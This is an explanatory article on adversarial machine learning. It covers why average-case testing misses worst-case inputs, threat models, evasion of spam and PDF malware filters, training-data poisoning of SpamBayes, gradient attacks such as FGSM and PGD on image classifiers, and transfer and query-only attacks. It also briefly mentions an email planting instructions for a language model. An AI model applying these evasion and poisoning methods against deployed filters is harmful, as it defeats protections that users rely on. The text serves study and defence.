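# Why machine learning is hard to secure against attackers who choose its inputs

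## The argument and its terms

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a spam filter, a developer collects messages that people have sorted into spam and ordinary mail. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a program, called the model, until its outputs agree with the sorting. The developer then deploys the model on messages that nobody has sorted. Malware detectors, face recognition and the large language models behind chatbots are built in broadly the same way.

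Many of these models are used where someone gains if the model fails. A spammer wants the filter to let an advertisement through, and a thief wants a stolen phone to accept a face that isn't the owner's. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference work on the subject, counts more than 11,000 papers in the field on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

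The field's central term is the *adversarial example*, an input that an attacker has designed to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. Ian Goodfellow, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, coined the phrase. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a simple case. Goodfellow photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, trying to find a setting unusual enough to fool a leading vision model, and the model returned a single tag, "material". Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for an ordinary input plus a small change, called the *perturbation*.

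The argument that machine learning models are hard to secure has two premises: the attacker chooses the inputs, and the defender cannot say how the model behaves across all the inputs it might receive. The conclusion is that attackers will find working attacks faster than defenders find ways to stop them.

The argument took roughly this shape in 2017, when Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, gave two reasons why existing defences were weak. The first is that security requires good outputs on every possible input, while models in practice work well on only a tiny fraction of them. The second is that an attacker finds an adversarial example by solving an optimisation problem, and mathematicians have no good tools for describing the solutions to such problems for neural networks, so it is very hard to argue that a given defence rules them out.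 Goodfellow and Papernot left the question in their title open. They noted that defenders seem to be ahead in cryptography, since a correctly implemented cipher keeps messages secret under reasonable assumptions, but that attackers seem to be ahead in physical conflict, since a nuclear bomb is much easier to build than a city that can withstand one.

A year later, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) made the case to a wider readership in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. They saw reason for pessimism in the number of possible inputs, since even a short string of zeros and ones has more possible versions than the universe has atoms. (About 266 digits are enough, taking the usual estimate of 10^80 atoms.) But they also hoped that, as classifiers improve, an attacker might find it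 impractical to search for inputs that the model reliably misclassifies, especially if the attacker cannot see inside the model.

The argument has a gap, because an input space too large to test helps attackers only if it contains failing inputs that they can find with little effort. A sorting routine also accepts more inputs than anyone could test, yet a programmer can prove from a few lines of code that it handles all of them. Nobody has a comparable proof for a neural network, or a formal definition of "photograph of a cat" to check such a proof against. Vassilev and colleagues draw the same contrast between machine learning and cryptography, and conclude that developers adopt most protections for machine learning because they appear to work in practice. The claim that attacks outpace defences is therefore empirical and depends on how easily attackers have found failures in particular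 systems.

### What ordinary testing measures

Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. This method assumes that the data are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). *Identically distributed* means that the test examples, and later the inputs in real use, come from the same source as the training examples, with the same mixture of common and rare cases. *Independent* means that no input depends on the ones before it. When both conditions hold, the error rate on the test set is a good estimate of the error rate after deployment.

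Test accuracy, however, only estimates an average. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), traced this limit to learning theory, whose guarantees cover only the expected (average) error on data from a given source. Inputs that the source almost never produces barely affect that average, so a model can be badly wrong on them and still score well. In the extreme, a model could reach 100% accuracy and still misclassify many inputs that have zero probability of appearing in a test.

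A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in research, has three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. This count is the *input dimension*. Each number can take 256 values, so there are 256^3072 possible images, or about 10^7398. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 test images at random and the model gets every one right. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

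That is an excellent result for a model whose users' inputs resemble the test set, but it is almost no guide to how the model will perform against an attacker. Nearly all of the 10^7398 images are coloured static that no camera would produce. The test had practically no chance of including them, or of including a holiday photograph with one precisely calculated change. If the model were right at the 0.03% limit, even an attacker who just drew images at random from the developer's own source would expect to find a failure after about 3,300 tries. Serious attackers instead look at how the output moves after each change to an image and keep the changes that bring it closer to the error they want.

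Average-case testing measures how often a model fails on typical inputs, while worst-case testing checks whether any input within the attacker's reach makes it fail. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, described the difference in terms of bounds. A tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist. Security requires an upper bound on that number, which Goodfellow and Papernot hoped to get from verification, a general argument that covers inputs nobody has tried.

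### How an attacker breaks the assumption

Sending unusual inputs breaks the "identically distributed" half of the i.i.d. assumption, and it need not take skill. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) collects pictures from Twitter that people had used to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The app was reasonably accurate on everyday photographs, but the pictures that fooled it included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The people who sent them presumably knew nothing about how the model worked.

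An attacker who repeats an input violates the assumption that inputs are independent. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) worked through the simplest version, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The attacker sends ordinary, unperturbed inputs until the model gets one wrong, then keeps resending that input. If the model has a 2% error rate, the first mistake comes, on average, on the 50th try (1 divided by 0.02). An attacker with 10,000 tries can then repeat the mistake 9,950 times, for a total of 9,951 errors and an error rate of 99.51%.

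In general, with m tries and an ordinary error rate r, the error rate under attack is about (m − 1/r) / m, which approaches 100% as m grows, for any r above zero. To hold it to 5% over 10,000 tries, the developer would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. Goodfellow thought this unachievable for many tasks, since some inputs are ambiguous even in principle. Adding randomness to the model's answers slows the attacker, because a mistake may not recur on the next try. But if the most likely answer to even one input is wrong, an attacker who records how often each input causes a mistake will find it and succeed at least half the time. Goodfellow proposed a model that keeps changing after deployment, so that an input that caused a mistake once may not do so again. He offered this as a direction for research, with only a toy demonstration.

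The calculation assumes that any mistake is useful to the attacker and that the attacker can profit from making the same one thousands of times. This is true of someone who spreads a single doctored image, but not of someone who has to get one particular message to one particular reader.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Whether a model is secure depends on who is attacking it. A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and without one, a claim about security has no definite meaning.

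An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong output the attacker chose. An intruder who wants to enter a guarded building by fooling its face recognition needs a targeted attack, because the system has to identify them as someone on the list of permitted people, not just fail to recognise them.

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers, and can compute which changes to an input will do the most harm. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Research papers use "black-box" loosely. Some let the attacker see the model's probabilities for every possible answer, while others reveal only the final answer, which gives the attacker much less information. Keeping a model secret offers limited protection. As Goodfellow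 explained in his 2018 lecture, an attacker can train a substitute model to imitate the target's answers, then find inputs that fool the substitute, which will often fool the target too.

An *adaptive* attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. The defender usually wins if the attacker has to commit to a method first, because the defender can then train the model on examples of that method. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defence and find a way around it. Goodfellow called this second situation extremely difficult for the defender and the main reason the problem was still unsolved. Anyone who deploys a model and leaves it running is in this situation. A *static test set*, a fixed collection of known attacks that researchers reuse to evaluate defences, tests the easier case, in which the attacker commits first. A good score on one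 is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who arrives later.

The attacker's abilities are the hardest part to specify. Research on images mostly uses a *norm bound*, a limit on the size of the perturbation. One version limits the largest change to any single number, and another limits the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two limits allow very different changes. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an attacker who may move each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8 can produce a change of length 8 × √3072, or about 443. An attacker with only a length limit of 443 could instead change just three numbers, moving each from one end of the scale to the other.

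*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when each is under attack within a stated bound. *Attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker gets the output they want. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack then makes it misclassify 60 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 30%. The attack success rate is 67%, counting only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Both figures depend on the attack used, so a better attack can only make them worse for the defender.

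Researchers use the norm bound for convenience. If the change to an image is small enough, the original label still applies, so they don't have to pay people to label the altered image. Goodfellow, who helped to establish the practice, described it in 2018 as a toy game for basic research and warned that real attacks would not keep to it. Gilmer and colleagues criticized it more strongly, noting that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change by any of the usual norms. The standard robustness figures also start from randomly chosen images, whereas a real attacker can often choose the starting image. High robust accuracy is therefore hard to achieve, but it does not show how a model would perform in the worst case.

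All of this concerns a model after training has ended. An attacker who can add or alter training examples can change the model itself, which Vassilev and colleagues call *poisoning* and classify separately from attacks at deployment. The two-premise argument does not cover poisoning or attempts to extract private training data from a model. Only systems that learn can be poisoned, but well-chosen inputs can also defeat hand-written rules, and they can fool people, as camouflage does. Gilmer and colleagues think learned models stand out because their failures can be counterintuitive and need not resemble the past failures of people or other software.

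### Control over inputs comes in degrees

Attackers can seldom choose a model's inputs without restriction. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks into five levels, from the most tightly constrained to the unconstrained.

| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| An ordinary input with a change that no person can detect | None that they found compelling |
| An ordinary input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright detector |
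| Any input that a person would take for genuine | A disguise worn past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Any input that carries a given payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Any input at all | A face shown to a stolen phone, with nobody watching |

Attackers at any of these grades may also face physical constraints and limits on the number of queries. A social media site might ban an account the first time it uploads a forbidden picture, which leaves little room for trial and error. An attacker may also ignore the model altogether if another method is easier. Researchers have shown that specially designed stickers can make a vision system misread a stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

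Goodfellow compared two systems at opposite ends of this range. A detector of faked images may be 99% accurate on a test collection and still be of little use, because a forger can upload candidates from anonymous accounts at no risk, see which ones the detector flags, and circulate one that it passed. The detector's approval then makes the fake more credible than it would have been without a detector. The second system is face recognition at the entrance to a secure building, where a guard photographs each visitor. An intruder who hopes to fool it with specially patterned glasses has to test every pair in person and risks arrest with each failure, so a low error rate does deter intruders. The protection weakens if the same face-recognition product is on open sale, because intruders can then buy a copy, try glasses on different people in private, and send only the person for whom a pair has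 worked.

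## Spam and malware filters whose inputs the attacker writes

Spam filters were among the first learned models to face opponents who made money by defeating them. The programmer Paul Graham popularised filters that learn from word counts in a 2002 essay. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam, although spammers had begun to write messages to get past such filters. In *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, Yerazunis (2004) found that most filters of this type levelled off at about 99.9%. Because the filter scores a message by its words, Graham saw only two ways for a spammer to get through: add more innocent words, or use fewer incriminating ones.

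### How a word-scoring filter works

The developer counts how often each word occurs in the training spam and in the legitimate training mail. A word's weight is the logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. Words typical of spam therefore get positive weights, and words typical of ordinary correspondence get negative ones. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the score of a message as a sum:

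score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term depends on what fraction of incoming mail is spam, and the sum runs over the words in the message. The filter blocks the message if the score is above a threshold, which the developer sets by deciding how much legitimate mail users can tolerate losing. The method is called naive Bayes, "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence.

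Suppose that half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero, and that the threshold is 2.5. The weights below are invented.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| pills | +3.0 |
| discount | +1.5 |
| order | +0.5 |
| Thursday | −1.0 |
| meeting | −2.3 |

A message containing "pills", "discount" and "order" scores 5.0, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score falls to 2.7, which is still too high, but adding "Thursday" as well lowers it to 1.7, and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact. Because the weights are natural logarithms, a score of 5.0 means odds of about 148 to 1 that the message is spam, and 1.7 means about 5.5 to 1. Those odds still favour spam but are below the threshold of 12 to 1. The spammer could instead misspell "pills" in a way that never occurred in the training mail. The new spelling has no weight, so the score drops to 2.0 and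 the message also gets through.

A sum like this does not depend on whether the words belong together, so "meeting" lowers the score by 2.3 even at the bottom of an advertisement for pills.

### Finding the right words

The example assumes that the spammer knows the weights. Graham argued in 2002 that spammers could not know them, because the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of the recipient's work, which differ for each person. John Graham-Cumming, who worked on a filter called POPFile, tested this argument with two attacks, which he presented at a conference in 2004 and recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

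The other attack used feedback. Each message contained a remote image that let the sender detect when the message had arrived, and Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the words from delivered messages. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message through. He considered the attack impractical, and users could stop it by switching off remote images. It still showed that an attacker who can observe a filter's decisions can evade the filter without inside knowledge of it.

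Lowd and Meek measured how much feedback an attacker needs. They trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both methods add up weights, but maximum entropy sets them to predict the labels as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then worked out how many extra words it would take to get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

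Padding spam with random dictionary words again failed. It made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already doing it. Words that were common in public texts, such as news articles, and rare in spam worked much better, and the attacker could choose them without sending any test messages. An attacker who could test words on the filter needed far fewer still.

| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes: words added (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words added (test messages) |
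|---|---|---|
| From the best public text, without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| By testing, taking the first words that help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| By testing, looking for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

When nobody was attacking, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of wrongly blocked mail. But an attacker could defeat it with nine well-chosen words, because it gave some words much larger negative weights than naive Bayes did. A developer who compared the two filters on ordinary test mail would have picked the one that was easier to attack.

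Whether 60,000 test messages is a lot depends on what the spammer gains by getting past the filter. Lowd and Meek thought that 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) also studied in theory how many queries an attacker needs to find a message that gets past a filter with close to the smallest possible change, measured, for example, by the number of words changed. They considered *linear* filters, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold. For these, the number of queries grows only as a fixed power of the number of features, instead of doubling with each new one. If the features vary continuously, the attacker can get as close to the smallest change as they like. If each feature is either present or absent and every change counts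 equally, the attacker can always find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. Neither attack requires reconstructing the filter. This matters in the second case because even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for it.

Attackers can find a linear filter's failures without searching the whole input space, but the proof does not extend to every classifier. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that lets through exactly two possible inputs. An attacker who has the less useful of the two can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. Linear filters are easier to attack because an attacker can learn about the words a few at a time.

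On the Hotmail data, with 23,000 English words to choose from, the attack needed a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 10 changes and 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. Limiting the choice to 1,000 common words cut the queries to about 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more changes. The number of changes was never more than 50% above the minimum. But in 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, the attack could not start because no swap of words in the body of the message changed the filter's decision.

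### Filtering as a game

A designer who expects such attacks can build the filter to account for them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter's owner loses 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much from a blocked legitimate message as from a missed spam message. The spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses one unit for each word added, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile. For every blocked message, the spammer finds the changes that would bring the score below the threshold for the fewest units, and makes them if the total is less than the gain.

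The designer can run this calculation backwards. When a message looks legitimate, the revised filter computes which spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one, and includes their probability when estimating how likely the message is to be spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the revised filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the revised filter missed 164.

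These results depend on assumptions that favour the defender. The defender knows the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer knows the original filter perfectly but doesn't know that it has changed. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic. In effect, the defender moves last, which the owner of a deployed filter can rarely do.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with each side responding to the other, and it never stabilized. Words that the spammer exploited in one round became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, which made them look legitimate again and worth exploiting in a later round.

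### Malware that still has to run

Malware authors have less freedom than spammers because changing the wrong part of a program may break it, whereas people can still read an advertisement with a few odd words in it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied this problem for malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013).

The detectors they attacked turn a file into a list of features, x, and compute a score, g(x), which is positive for files they classify as malicious. The attacker looks for the lowest score within a set distance of the original file. The weights of a linear detector give the best direction of change at every point, but in a non-linear model, such as a neural network, the best direction varies from point to point. The attacker therefore computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each feature affects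 the score, takes a short step that lowers the score, and repeats. If a step goes beyond the permitted distance, the attacker moves back to the nearest permitted point. Other researchers soon used gradients to fool image classifiers too.

This search can fail because it may lead to combinations of features that no real file has. The training data contain almost no evidence about such combinations, so the score for them is unreliable and the attacker may get stuck. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term that favours files resembling known legitimate ones. The attacker then usually has to make more changes but is more likely to succeed. They also considered an attacker who knows the features and the type of model but cannot see inside the detector, and so works on a substitute trained on similar files.

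Removing content from a malicious PDF is not feasible, so the attacker can only add to it. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, reports experiments in which adding fewer than ten keywords was still enough to evade a linear detector. It describes these as the first experiments to show that attackers could also evade non-linear malware detectors.

An attacker who can only add features can still have room to evade a filter. A spammer limited to adding words could not misspell "pills", but could still add "meeting" and "Thursday". Suppose that a malware detector uses 1,000 yes-or-no features and a file already has 100 of them. The attacker can add any combination of the other 900, which gives 2^900 choices, or about 10^271. If the detector is linear, the attacker doesn't need to search through these combinations and can start by adding the feature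 with the most negative weight.

An attacker's room to alter malware depends on what the detector examines. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 review of the field by Biggio and Roli, points out that malware authors can insert instructions that never execute. These change the file's contents but not what the program does, so they may fool a detector that only inspects the file. They have no effect on a detector that runs the program and records its behaviour.

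A designer could also completely block attacks that add features by allowing no negative weights, since no added feature could then lower the score. But such a detector would ignore all evidence that a file is harmless, so it would either block more legitimate files or need a higher threshold that lets more malware through. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes a similar general trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It cites a highly accurate antivirus engine, already in use, that researchers reverse-engineered. As in the good-word attack, they could deceive the engine by attaching to malware certain sequences of characters that its model strongly associated with harmless files.

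Attack success rates vary greatly between targets. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews earlier tests on Windows programs. One attack evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, 60% of the time. Another succeeded 69% of the time against a model built from decision trees, but only 13% of the time against MalConv. A third, which used software that learned by trial and error which changes to make, succeeded 48.3% of the time against commercial antivirus products, less than against its research targets. The highest rates, 98% to 100%, were for generated vectors, the lists of numbers that a classifier takes as input. An attacker would still have to turn such a list into a working program, so these rates are weaker evidence about practical attacks. All of these rates come from researchers' tests, not from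 criminal campaigns. Still, a 48.3% success rate is high when an attacker can make several versions of a program and needs only one to get through.

Payment fraud has a similar constraint, because the altered transaction still has to make money. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which has the same title as Dalvi's paper, gives the example of fraudsters who discover that a very large transaction attracts attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones, each of which brings in less. The example is illustrative and doesn't measure how often deployed fraud detectors fail.

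### Whether real attackers need optimisation

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, states a common objection to this research in its title. If criminals rarely use optimisation, defences against it may stop few real attacks.

The history of spam gives the objection some support. In *Machine Learning in Spam Filtering*, Levine shows how hand-written rules for a single drug name grew to cover digits in place of letters, and then stray punctuation between them. Biggio and Roli describe a longer contest that began in 2005, when spammers started putting their text inside images to get past text filters. Filter developers responded by storing fingerprints of known spam images and using software to extract the text. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted text websites use to block bots. Developers trained new classifiers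 on the visual features of the images, and image spam declined. Throughout this contest, the spammers needed only to see which messages got through and try something else.

Attackers have no reason to use a difficult method while an easy one works. If a misspelling gets a message through, they don't need to compute a gradient. The simplicity of real attacks is therefore weak evidence that filters could withstand better ones. Optimised attacks can show how much protection would remain after developers had dealt with the simple tricks.

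The objection limits what we can conclude from the laboratory results. A filter that misses every message in an experiment may still catch nearly all the spam that people actually send. In 2006, Graham-Cumming reviewed the published attacks on Bayesian filters and judged them real but "either impractical or defeatable".

### Why spam filters remain useful

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. In their experiments, adding words to spam cut the amount that the filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. They then retrained the filters on 5,000 further messages, giving these extra weight and altering the spam among them in the same way. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack. However, the added words in the test spam came from the same lists as those in the retraining messages. A spammer with a new list might have done better, and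 Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Retraining also gives attackers some influence over the model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controls just 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless. Graham-Cumming attacked a filter that retrained itself on every message it received. He sent it 341,700 junk messages, each containing a single made-up word, and its detection rate fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. The attack took a great deal of effort to get about 100 extra spam messages through, and the filter's owner could prevent it by deleting rare words from the database.

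Filters can also use information that the spammer does not write. Levine distinguishes a message's contents from its metadata, such as the network address of the connecting machine, the sender and recipient addresses, and the time of arrival. A spammer can invent the sender address as easily as the text. The network address is harder to fake because it belongs to the connecting machine. A mail provider can record how much spam has come from each network address. Spammers can rent or hijack other machines, but that costs money, and each new address becomes less useful as the provider receives spam from it. Checking a network address also takes little computing work, because the server can do it before it accepts the message.

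Filters make spam more expensive to send, which matters because spammers depend on volume. Their costs rise if they have to test thousands of messages, find new words each time the filter is retrained and keep replacing their machines. A filter that stops 99% of spam is useful even if a determined sender could get any particular message past it.

That is less comforting when an attacker needs only one success, as may be true of malware, or of an email that plants instructions for a language model that acts on what it reads. Hoffman notes that attackers often need a tool to work only once, while defenders need one that works reliably under changing conditions. Many security services therefore closely supervise their learned detectors and combine them with other techniques to limit the damage when a detector fails.

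## Image classifiers fooled by small changes

Someone who attacks an image classifier can change every pixel by an amount too small to see, whereas a spammer has to add or alter whole words and a malware author has to keep the program running. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that such changes could make the leading image classifiers of the time give almost any answer. They were studying what neural networks learn rather than how to secure them. They pointed out that a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows, so a good classifier ought to ignore it.

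### The discovery

For each image, Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the network output it. Finding the exact answer is too hard, so they used a standard optimisation method to minimise the sum of the perturbation's size and the *loss*, which measures how far the network's output is from a given label, here the wrong one. They adjusted the relative weight of the two until the label changed.

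"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes tests on small networks that read handwritten digits, on AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. For every image they tried, the researchers found an adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that the network misclassified. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The average change per pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

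Random changes did far less damage than changes designed to fool the classifier. One digit-reading network misread 1.54% of ordinary test images. Designed perturbations with an average size of 0.065 reduced its accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on only 4.3% of images. When the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, about half the answers were still right.

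Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They suggested that the examples might be extremely rare but so finely scattered, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, that almost every image has one close to it.

### Why many small changes add up

A simpler explanation came a year later from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts with a linear classifier, which scores an image by a weighted sum, as the spam filters did with words. If x is the image, w the list of weights and η the perturbation, the new score is

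w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose the attacker may change each number by at most e. The best attack raises every number that has a positive weight by e and lowers every number that has a negative weight by e. Every change then pushes the score the same way. If there are n numbers and every weight has size m, the score moves by

e · m · n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If the weight m is 0.01, a value invented for this example, and the change e is 1/255, the smallest that an ordinary image file can record, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, as it was for the spam filter, the odds change by a factor of about 366.

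Now suppose a tester moves each number by the same amount but tosses a coin to choose the direction. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net change is typically e · m · √n in size, which here is about 0.015, enough to change the odds by 1.5%.

The attacker's shift is larger than the tester's by a factor of √n, whatever the values of e and m. The factor is 28 for a digit image of 784 pixels, 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 388 for the larger image. (Weights may well be smaller in models that take larger images, which would reduce both shifts but not the ratio between them.)

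Random testing therefore has almost no chance of finding a change that an attacker can calculate directly. In the example, the probability that changes chosen by coin toss would move the score by even 1 is below 10^-900.

Optimised changes also cause more errors than random ones when they look nothing like pixel noise. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) added artificial snow to photographs, among other distortions. Snow arranged by an optimiser caused more errors than heavier snow placed at random.

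### Following the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same calculation to work. Designers build them largely from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. Near any particular image, the gradient of the loss, which has one entry for each number in the image, can then replace the weights in the calculation.

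The *fast gradient sign method* uses this directly. The attacker runs the image x through the network and computes the loss J for the correct label y. One backward pass, the same computation that developers use in training, gives the gradient with respect to every pixel. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each pixel by e in that direction:

x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Finally, the attacker clips any pixel value outside the valid range. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and moves each pixel in the opposite direction, to reduce that loss.

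In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues made GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a panda as a gibbon by changing the pixel values by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. They also measured error rates on whole test sets.

| Model and data | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, handwritten digits | 99.9% | 79.3% |
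| Neural network, handwritten digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Neural network, small colour photographs | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The bound for the digits was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size is easy to see, but people can still read the digits without difficulty because the originals are almost pure black and white. For the photographs, the bound was 0.1, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values.

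Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on digits with random noise of up to the same size. Its error rate under attack was still between 86% and 90%, depending on the type of noise. This suggests that ordinary noise doesn't come close to the worst case.

They then varied e while keeping the direction fixed. Wrong answers appeared across long, unbroken ranges of e, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to rational numbers. So an attacker who moves far enough in roughly the right direction does not need to hit a precise spot.

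A single-step attack gains very little from larger changes, because the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide further away. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the fast gradient sign method produces error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when the limit on the change to each pixel ranges from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale.

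*Projected gradient descent*, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many small steps instead. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes the procedure, which with a limit on each pixel runs as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −e and +e to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
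3. Return any pixel that has moved too far to the nearest permitted value. With a bound of 8, a pixel that began at 100 and has reached 110 goes back to 108.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, computing a new gradient each time.

Biggio and colleagues had used much the same loop against PDF malware detectors. The random start lets an attacker run the search several times and keep the best result. A failed search doesn't prove the image is safe, because finding the worst permitted perturbation is NP-hard in general, as Gilmer and colleagues point out.

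### Attacks without the weights

Both gradient methods require the model's weights. An attacker who lacks them can use a substitute model, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Szegedy and colleagues had already measured this effect, called *transfer*. They split 60,000 training digits in half and trained separate networks on each half. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half raised the error of a network trained on the other from about 2% to 5.9%. Enlarging the perturbations to a size of 0.1 raised the error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

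Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer between models because different models learn similar things from similar data. When a linear classifier and a neural network both misread an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Combining models therefore gives little protection. Twelve networks voting together had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all of them, and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

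The attacker can also work from the target's answers alone. If a service reports probabilities, the attacker can slightly change one color value of one pixel, see how the probability of the correct label moves, and so estimate one entry of the gradient. This naive method takes 150,529 queries to estimate one full gradient for a 224 by 224 color image, including one query for the original. A service that limits or charges for queries therefore has some protection. Hiding or distorting the gradient does not give the same protection. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that an attacker can recover the gradient through queries.

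Some query-only attacks need no gradient. Gilmer and colleagues drew randomly placed lines across handwritten digits and submitted the images to the strongest defended digit classifier of the time, which nobody had broken within the bound it was designed for. They found an error after a median of six queries. The lines were obvious, but people could still read the digits.

### Patterns that people do not see

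The linear explanation accounts for how small changes add up, but not for why training gives weight to patterns that people don't notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that these patterns are real evidence about the label. The paper calls a feature *useful* if it correlates with the correct label across the data. A useful feature is *non-robust* if an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation with a permitted perturbation. Standard training aims only at accuracy, so nothing in its objective favors a cat's ears over an equally predictive pattern that no person can see.

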